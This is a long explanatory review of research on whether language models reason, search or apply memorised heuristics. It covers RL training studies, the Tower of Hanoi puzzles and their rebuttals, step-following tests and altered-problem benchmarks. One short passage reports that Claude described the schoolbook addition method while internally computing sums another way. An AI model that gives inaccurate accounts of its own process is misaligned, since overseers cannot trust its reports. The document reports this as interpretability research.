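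Before training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked fairly often, while Llama seldom did either. The researchers then trained Llama briefly on example solutions that contained these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. It did so even when all the example solutions were wrong, so it must have benefited from the way the puzzles were worked through rather than from the answers. When the examples were filled with meaningless placeholders, Llama's accuracy stayed at about 30% to 35%.

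When the examples contained four habits, training with rewards made the models check and backtrack more, but work backwards from the target and set intermediate goals less. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. Counting phrases that express doubt would have missed this search.

Base models therefore differ in how much they backtrack, and a model can have part of what it needs to backtrack without using it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B that typically appears shortly before a passage of backtracking. Adding this pattern to a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into the same Llama made it write words such as "wait" more often, but adding it to the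 base model did not. The base model already had the pattern, and further training linked it to backtracking. The pattern also appears where the model doesn't backtrack, so it is at most one part of the mechanism, and the study covers only one distilled model.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from base models. They used each reasoning model's hidden states to sort the sentences it wrote into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they found a change to the base model's hidden states that made it more likely to write that kind of sentence. They then had the base model write the solutions. Wherever the reasoning model would have preferred a different token, they used the reasoning model's hidden state to choose which change to apply.

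For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model. The researchers had to intervene at only 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of the models, choosing the category at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. For distilled models, the full method closed 11% of the gap on average, perhaps because those models had learned kinds of steps that their base models lacked, or because the method works less well on distilled models.

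Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Learning this can still improve a model a lot. QwQ, for example, often dropped a sound approach too early, so better timing would have helped it more than new methods.

### Borrowing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the decisions that account for the gain from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards, which raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Before training, they removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training set.

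The researchers first tested whether training had only strengthened the base model's existing preferences. Power sampling strengthens those preferences without training, by raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescaling. If two responses have probabilities of 60% and 40%, for example, the first becomes about 84% likely. Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME, and on the easier MATH problems it recovered only 18% to 27% of the benefit of training in three pairs of models. So the training did more than favour the responses the base model was already most likely to give. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because power sampling also produced more responses that ended without an answer.

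The main experiment mixed the two models within each response. At every step, both models read the same text and the program compared their most likely next tokens. Where these agreed, the base model chose the next token in its usual way, with some randomness. Where they differed, the program used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions, and pass@1 rose to 18.4%. The share of the gain recovered was therefore:

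(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5%

Further tests separated the effects of different tokens:

| Who writes the solution | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, using the base model's own likeliest token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% | 20.8% |
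| Mixed system | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", and that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Later tokens mattered more, adding another 5.2 percentage points after the same opening. Most of this improvement disappeared when the base model used its own most likely token at the same positions, so the benefit depended on the trained model's specific tokens.

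The trained model also writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But using a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into the base model's responses halved its accuracy. In one successful response by the mixed system, "Wait" came right after the sum 404 + 405 = 809 and led to a check for double counting. A rule that inserts "Wait" after every formula of a certain kind will often interrupt reasoning that is going well.

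Zhang and colleagues then gave each system 256 attempts per problem. The base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training no longer gave an advantage, as Yue and colleagues had also found. The mixed system solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 percentage points, but its lead over the base model could be chance. Choosing one model at random for each whole response, in proportions that gave about the same pass@1, solved only 61.5%, so the extra successes came from combining the models within a response. This takes more computing, because both models run at every token.

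### Do better choices make a new strategy?

The mixed system's responses average 6,217 tokens, so borrowing 4% of them means about 250 borrowed tokens per response. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 of its successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the replacements in these responses changed ordinary words, often only the phrasing, and about 2% were openings or pauses such as "Wait". Many of the 250 probably don't matter, but nobody has yet separated the important ones from the rest.

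Each borrowed token also changes the rest of the response. On its own, the base model generates an average of 3,248 tokens per response. In the mixed system, it still generates 96% of the tokens, but the responses are about twice as long. In the seating puzzle, choosing to start with A or C takes a single token, but it determines whether the solver reaches a dead end.

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, define a strategy as the broad, reusable procedure behind a solution, not its wording. A proof by contradiction and a proof by induction follow different strategies, even if they share many sentences. In controlled tasks such as sorting lists and finding paths, they could read information about strategy from a base model's hidden states before any further training. By this definition, borrowed tokens could change a model's strategy,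 but counting them can't show whether they did. Researchers would have to compare the solutions' methods and check whether the base model ever uses them on its own.

Even that comparison doesn't draw a sharp line between new strategies and old ones. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct choices in a row, and the base model makes each one with a probability of one half. It will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises each probability to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. Nothing in the solution is new, since the base model often took every step. But the base model would almost certainly fail in 256 attempts, so a test of that size would count the solution as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce any solution. They chose numbers of attempts that are feasible to run, so their results concern what a base model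 can reach in practice.

In the AIME experiment, the base model could already calculate and write out most of a solution, and training improved its choices along the way. In terms of search, training gave it a better heuristic for choosing what to try, or a better test for what to keep. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show that training created solutions unavailable to the base model, since the mixed system needs both models, and 256 attempts can't reveal everything either model could write.

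### How models lose alternatives

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, from May 2026, proposes that scores fall at large k because of the training text. A written solution often reaches a "fork in the road," where it takes one of several possible routes without explaining why. A model trained on many such solutions may become confident about which route to take without learning how to choose between them.

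Researchers trained small models to find a path through a graph that branches at the start. When the example solutions ran from start to goal, they began with the correct branch but didn't show how to choose it. Pass@1 kept rising during training, but pass@k for large k rose and then fell. By the end, the models were highly confident in the branch they chose, whether or not it was right. When the solutions ran backwards from the goal, the models had no branch to choose, and scores soon became almost perfect and stayed there. These models learned by imitating solutions, but the researchers found the same contrast under reinforcement learning.

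The arrangement of the examples mattered in ordinary mathematics too. Half of the solutions in one training set were in plain language and half were Python programs. Scores at large k eventually fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but fell only a little when every problem came with both.

Making the models vary their first few tokens recovered some of the lost solutions without further training. This fits the AIME experiment, in which the base model's 16 responses to a problem began in 15.6 different ways on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. Such narrowing may also contribute to the default solutions that Hou and Tang found.

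A narrower range of attempts doesn't necessarily mean less search. Pass@k measures variety across separate attempts, but a model can also try several approaches within one response. A trained model that always starts the same way but backtracks when that approach fails may search more than a base model that commits to a different guess each time.

### Noughts and crosses

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined what training changes inside a model. They used noughts and crosses, which is small enough for a program to calculate the best moves in all 5,478 legal positions. They trained three models, each with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, by rewarding them for finding these moves. The trained models found a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and set-up, compared with 0.4% to 8% for untrained models made to answer in the same format.

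The researchers then used probes to look for concepts in the hidden states. Even before training, the probes could easily read whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, and training made the game's progress much more prominent. Strategic situations, such as having to block a line, and symmetry, the fact that a rotated or reflected board is the same position, remained weakly represented, and probes could read neither any better after training. The best model's accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn in text characters instead of described in words.

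Each model also chose matching moves on equivalent boards only about 57% of the time, whether or not it had trained on that group of boards. This is weaker evidence against search than it seems, because many positions have several best moves. A program that searches the whole game and then plays the lowest-numbered best square would also fail to match its moves on a rotated board, yet it would play perfectly without the concept of symmetry.

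A more serious limitation is that Nagar and Tan read the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning, so they would have missed a search that took place in the text. Their results do show that a model's play can improve greatly without any sign that it has formed the concepts people use to explain good play, as one would expect if it had learned better heuristics.

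### Small models and large ones

The largest models in these training comparisons have 32 billion weights, and the detailed experiments on AIME and noughts and crosses used much smaller ones. Kimi K2, by comparison, has a trillion weights. Most of the training runs were also short and covered a narrow range of problems.

Greater size could favour either side of the dispute. A larger base model already has more strategies for reinforcement learning to select from. Gandhi and colleagues found more of the useful habits in a 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the small one, although the larger model still backtracked little. But a larger model also solves harder problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce and could help it teach new strategies.

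Over many rounds, repeated selection could also enable a model to solve problems far outside its base model's practical range, even if each round only made existing behaviour more likely. Once training has made a rare success common, the model may begin to succeed occasionally on problems that it always failed before, and the next round can reinforce those successes. Cai and colleagues found that the number of training problems their models could not solve fell over three rounds, though with a stronger model's help.

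Outsiders can't run the pass@k comparison on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the base versions. Proofs of open problems are more direct evidence of what those models can do, but without the base versions, outsiders can't tell from the proofs how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning.

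## Can models reliably carry out a procedure they are given?

Language models often make mistakes on procedures that a patient child could follow. If they only executed prescribed procedures, they should be good at it, like a pocket calculator, which considers no alternatives and almost never gets a sum wrong. Researchers disagree about what the models' failures mean.

### Four puzzles from Apple

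The best-known evidence comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that can grow while their rules stay the same:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
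- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that don't write long reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. Around that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

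Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution. To move ten discs to the third peg, move the top nine to the second peg, move the largest disc to the third, and then move the nine on top of it. Each stack of nine is moved the same way, starting with its top eight, and so on down to a single disc. The player never has to compare two options. Shojaee and colleagues put this procedure in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same number of discs as without it.

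They found this surprising because working out a solution should take far more effort than following one. But they also say that the models had probably seen the solution in training, so the prompt may have added nothing new. To answer this objection, they repeated the test with Checker Jumping, where the models were less likely to know the method, and again saw no improvement. This answer is weaker than it seems because the algorithm they supplied tries each possible move in turn, and they instructed the model to use backtracking. The model therefore still had to search, so only the Tower of Hanoi test shows a failure to carry out a fixed procedure.

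### Output limits and an impossible puzzle

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat for three can take at most five pairs across, while a boat for four can take any number. Apple's researchers had used a boat for three with six or more pairs and counted every answer as a failure.

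Lawsen also argues that long solutions ran into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can write out the solution for 12 discs but not for 13. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well below that size and suggests that they cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

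Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, but their main finding still holds. With ten discs, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves, whereas a model that merely stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran Tower of Hanoi with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, and none of them reached its token limit.

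In the other experiment, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran few trials. Lawsen takes this as proof that the models understand the solution. The result shows that they can state the procedure, but they may have retrieved the program, since programmers have published it many times. It also doesn't show that a model can carry out the procedure itself.

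### Small errors over many moves

A system can know a procedure, apply it correctly almost every time, and still fail at a long task. If each move is correct with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of T correct moves in a row is p^T. This is how it works out for Tower of Hanoi:

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
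| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model with the same accuracy per move goes from likely to succeed to almost certain to fail within a few discs. This collapse is therefore poor evidence that the model has reached the limit of its reasoning, since a person copying out a thousand moves by hand might do no better.

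The formula can also be turned round to give the number of moves a model can make before its chance of a perfect run falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at one half, a model can complete about 69 moves at 99% accuracy per move, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete a task about ten times as long.

Compounding errors explain much of Apple's Tower of Hanoi result. A first error around move 100 suggests an accuracy of about 99% per move. At that accuracy, a model would solve the puzzle 28% of the time with seven discs and 8% of the time with eight, close to where the models began to fail. Shojaee and colleagues found it strange that a model could fail before move 50 with 12 discs but get past move 100 with ten. But at 99% accuracy, 39% of runs would go wrong in the first 50 moves and 37% would get past move 100, so we should expect such differences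 between single runs.

An error rate of 1% per move doesn't explain all the results. At that rate, a model would fail the five-disc Tower of Hanoi more than a quarter of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at that size, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, so 99% accuracy per move would give a 90% chance of success, but Claude usually failed it, sometimes by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would mean that the models relied on familiarity with a puzzle. River Crossing also requires choosing among several possible crossings, so Claude may have failed at search.

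### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −5, the totals are 12 and then 7.

Most of the models got the first total right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more of these answers were wrong, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 were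 almost perfect when all the earlier answers were right, but they too got worse when some were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. But the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because training rewarded them for correct answers, or because the program removed their earlier reasoning before each new turn.

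The researchers then tested how many words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than about six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps, compared with about one in 500 for Gemini. These models date from 2025, and the task is easier than one in which each step depends on the last, because a model can add the numbers in any order.

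In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested models on procedures whose steps do depend on one another. Each procedure starts from two numbers, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier numbers. For example, starting from 6 and 2, a model might have to compute 6 + 2 = 8, then 8 − 2 = 6, then 6 / 2 = 3, then 3 × 8 = 24, then 24 − 6 = 18.

Across 15 models with downloadable weights, average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Kimi K2.5, which has over a trillion weights, was among the models whose accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points. Accuracy also fell when steps used results from further back in the procedure. In the ten models that usually wrote out their steps, the share of steps completed before the first error dropped from 89% to 28%. The first error was most often in arithmetic, but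 on longer procedures a growing share of first errors came from using the wrong earlier result or skipping a step.

The averages make models look worse at following steps than they are. They include Mistral-7B, whose accuracy was close to zero at every length. On the longest procedures, 43% of the wrong answers were cases where the model gave no readable answer. Some of the multiplications also produced numbers with more than a hundred digits. But accuracy still fell from about 60% to 34% when all values stayed below 100, so large numbers explain only part of the drop. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

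### Later models and the hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) retested two of Apple's puzzles in *LEAD* on newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both set to low reasoning effort. This time, the prompt for Checker Jumping contained a strategy that determines each move. In one set-up, a program prompted the model for one move at a time and showed it only the current position, so earlier mistakes could not mislead it.

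In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread fairly evenly across steps, and with up to 12 discs its error rate was at most 8% on any step. A program can correct errors of this kind by querying the model several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this approach to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake, though much of that reliability came from the surrounding program.

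In Checker Jumping, by contrast, the models got most steps right almost every time but failed on a few of them more than half the time. Voting increases errors on those steps because the wrong answer usually wins. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side, none with 15 and 96% with 16. Compounding error can't produce this pattern, since the puzzle with 16 is longer than the one with 15. The hard steps also differed largely between models, so they can't simply be the positions where the strategy is hardest to apply. The models probably relied partly on heuristics that fail in particular positions, since a model that applied the same rule in the same way everywhere would not fail repeatedly at particular steps.

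Pushkin and Abbé got past many of the hard steps by having the model write out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed. The program did this from the current position and the previous one, and counted what each sequence implied for the disputed move. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 15 checkers a side and 80% of those with 17. Looking ahead made these models better at following a fixed procedure, even though the rule already determines the next move and lookahead should be unnecessary.

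Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but the article includes no data for this. The improvement from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 at least fits the trend he describes. Kambhampati, who thinks the models perform approximate retrieval, agrees that newer ones can follow more steps. He calls the limit their "inference horizon" and thinks training extends it, mostly without teaching them the underlying algorithm. Longer error-free runs alone can't settle this disagreement. The positions of the remaining errors would be more informative, because a model that had learned the algorithm should not keep failing at the same few steps.

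### Following a grammar

Some sets of rules leave open which rule to apply next. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) at New York University tested models on this with made-up grammars. Each grammar is a list of rules for replacing one symbol with two others or with a word, and the model has to decide whether the rules can produce a given string of words. If the first rule splits a five-word string into two parts, the split could come after any of the first four words, and further rules must then produce each part. In one successful answer, GPT-4.1 mini listed all four splits and found one that worked.

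The models could do this for small grammars and short strings. Over the whole test, however, o3 was right 70% of the time, o4-mini 59% and GPT-4.1 54%, where guessing would give 50%. On grammars with nearly 500 rules that replace one symbol with two, all eight models performed at or near chance.

A standard algorithm can solve all of these problems, but its work grows with the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times as much work. The models' written reasoning grew much more slowly and then got shorter, usually after filling only about a tenth of the available space. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models. As the strings got longer, the models moved from working through the rules to guessing from superficial features. One model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. OpenAI doesn't show the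 reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token use followed a similar curve.

So these models from spring 2025 often failed because they stopped applying a method they could describe and use on easier cases, not because they made an error somewhere in a long calculation. Tal Linzen, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

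*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports a further sharp drop in performance when a rule can apply only next to certain other symbols. Most models also did worse on grammars that allow several derivations at once than on those that don't. One reasoning model did better on them, which the paper attributes to the model's skill at exploring different derivations.

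### How Claude adds and how it says it adds

A model can also describe one procedure and use another. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 immediately, it estimates the sum and computes the exact last digit along separate, parallel routes, then combines the two results. If the estimate is in the nineties, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

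When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding within a forward pass because nothing in its training text showed it how.

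The tracing may have missed other routes, but Claude's account is still poor evidence of how it reached 95. Claude might well use the schoolbook method if it wrote the sum out column by column. Similarly, writing a correct program for Tower of Hanoi is poor evidence that a model follows that program when it lists the moves.

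## What happens when problems are altered or their rules are new?

Researchers often alter known problems to find out how much a model relies on memory. They keep the required reasoning the same but change details that memory would depend on, such as the numbers, the names or the listed answers, and then measure how far accuracy falls.

It's hard to change a problem's rules while keeping the reasoning exactly the same. In base nine, for example, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 36 + 47 is 84, not 83. The column method still works, but anyone who knows by heart that 6 + 7 is 13 has to convert that to one nine and four. Each column takes more work, and people make more mistakes too. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and people's falls from 98% to 84% on the same questions, the model's drop is poor evidence that it was relying on memory.

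Altered problems that are published online can enter the training data of later models. Those models may then solve the problems from memory, which the alterations were meant to prevent.

### Base nine and small kiwis

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023), the best-known early study, tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and in a counterfactual form with one assumption changed. The counterfactual tasks included arithmetic in other bases, chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, and a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base ten but made many more mistakes in base nine. Simple check questions, such as which number comes next in the new base, helped show whether a model had understood the change.

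The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, so they weren't only repeating memorized answers. But they did consistently worse than on the originals. Heuristics like those that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B would produce this pattern, because a rule of thumb tuned to sums in base ten helps little in base nine.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Many models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, but GPT-4o scored about 95% on both.

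Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is still 190, yet some models subtracted the five. With such remarks, GPT-4o scored about 63% and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview about 77%, while the weakest models' accuracy fell by around 65%. Nearly every number in a school problem affects the answer, so using them all is a good heuristic unless one is irrelevant. The mistake is better evidence that models use this heuristic than that they memorised answers.

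### Alice's brother

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler puzzle. For example, if Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers made four variations by changing only the two numbers, which never exceeded 7, and ran each variation at least 30 times.

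GPT-4o was right 59% of the time on average, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models did far worse, and some were never right. Accuracy also differed greatly between variations. GPT-4, for example, was almost always right on one and almost always wrong on another.

As a control, the researchers kept the sentence about Alice's family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle and also requires noticing that Alice is a girl. Models that failed the original puzzle did well on these questions, and the swings mostly disappeared. So the models could handle the basic family relations and the arithmetic with these numbers. The GSM-Symbolic results are weaker evidence here, and Nezhurina and colleagues argue that those results show no breakdown in strong models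 when only the template's details change.

A system that reliably added one to the number of sisters, or one that searched for the answer, would do equally well on every variation. The swings are therefore evidence against both explanations. But a small bias can cause a large swing. If a model is almost evenly balanced between 6 and 7, a slight bias toward one could determine most of its answers. The researchers also found completely correct reasoning in some responses from the larger models, so those models could produce the right method but did not use it reliably.

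Early reasoning models did better on average and still swung widely. This table compares their scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with their scores on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings:

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
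| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview scored above 70% on average across the friends puzzle and two harder versions, and their scores varied only slightly. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these models had seen similar puzzles in training.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the original puzzle, and solved it almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. Its accuracy fell sharply on a version with both Alice and Bob, which was not yet public. To test whether leaked test questions could cause this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most variations, and it also solved the Bob version, but it still failed when both names appeared.

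This shows only that leakage could have produced Claude's results. One month is very little time for a new puzzle to enter a model's training data, although similar riddles about siblings are much older. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their variations aren't very diverse.

### Taking away the right answer

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, altered multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that had learned only to associate a question with its answer would no longer find that answer on the list.

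When the right answer was missing from the choices, accuracy dropped by between 10% and 93% across 16 models, and several large, widely used ones fell below chance. The drops were much smaller in recent models trained for reasoning, but model size was a poor predictor of the drop. Translating the questions between English and Spanish made little difference. The models did slightly better on a private set of exam questions than on the public MMLU test, so exposure to the public questions had not given them an overall advantage. But their scores dropped more on the public questions, which suggests that the models remembered some of those questions.

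The change doesn't always require a small search, although the researchers say it forces a model to rule out every other option. Someone asked for 17 + 25 and offered 40, 41, 43 and "None of the other answers" can calculate 42, see that it's missing and pick the last option without considering the others. Scores below chance also suggest a problem besides missing knowledge, since random guessing would score higher. A model with such scores must be avoiding the last option or favouring a wrong one, perhaps because "none" is rarely correct in the exams it learned from.

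### When researchers know the training data

Outsiders can only guess what commercial models were trained on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), by Zhao, Tan and colleagues, avoids this problem by training very small networks from scratch on short strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns LAMP into YNZC. Another shifts the positions of the letters, which could turn YNZC into NZCY. The networks learned to write out the intermediate string before the answer.

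The networks were perfect on combinations of operations they had trained on, but almost never right on a new combination of the same operations. They also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training. Training on a few examples of a new type quickly fixed the problem for that type. The researchers concluded that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and is unreliable outside them.

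The result clearly shows that those networks had learned neither operation as a reusable step. It's weak evidence about large models, because training on only a few combinations doesn't require a network to learn reusable steps. Saparov and colleagues found something similar with graph search, where the choice of training examples determined whether a network learned a general method or a shortcut. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine, including critics such as Kambhampati and Mitchell, all accepted that failures of smaller open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

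### Current models on easy questions

The newest models rarely fail questions like these when asked once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that are easy for people. The set has 136 original questions and three versions of each with small changes, such as new names or a different layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

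The researchers also measured how reliably each model solved a whole family. They asked every question six times and calculated the chance that four attempts picked at random would all be correct. If five of the six were correct, that chance is one third. A family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so a single mistake in 24 attempts reduces it from 100% to 33%. The five best models averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

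If Astra's mistakes were spread evenly, its 97.8% accuracy per attempt would give it only a 70% chance of answering correctly 16 times in a row. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on just one and solved the other three on every attempt.

As in the Alice puzzle, surface details seem to decide the outcome. But different models often failed on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong. That version may have been harder, although the reviewers tried to keep the difficulty equal. Kelly and colleagues can't settle this by comparing the models with people, because people answered only the original questions.

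A language model that classified the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction in a picture, rather than to reasoning. More reasoning did little to help on visual questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 66.8% to 69.9% on these questions, compared with an increase from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic ones.

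In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version, or accepted a false premise. Altered problems are meant to expose this kind of error, which still occurs but now makes up a small share of a small number of mistakes. Most of the 132 failures to carry out simple text procedures came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

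People also made mistakes. On the original questions in the final set, they were right 91% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. In an earlier, larger set, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. The researchers chose questions that earlier models sometimes got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions.

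### Finding the rule

A fixed procedure could get every answer right in all of these tests, but the solver of an ARC-AGI test has to work out the procedure first. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, and the ARC Prize foundation now runs the tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as digits, with one digit for each colour and 0 for the background.

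Here is a small puzzle of this type:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test

1000    0000       5500    5500       0700
0033 →  0033       5500 →  5500       0004 →  ?
0030    0030       0002    0000       0044
```

A solver might guess from the first example that the rule is to keep the lower shape, but in the second example the upper shape stays. Keeping the larger shape fits both examples, and in the test grid it leaves the three 4s. A solver who proposes rules, tries them on the examples and drops those that fail is searching, while one who notices at once that the larger shape always stays may be using a heuristic.

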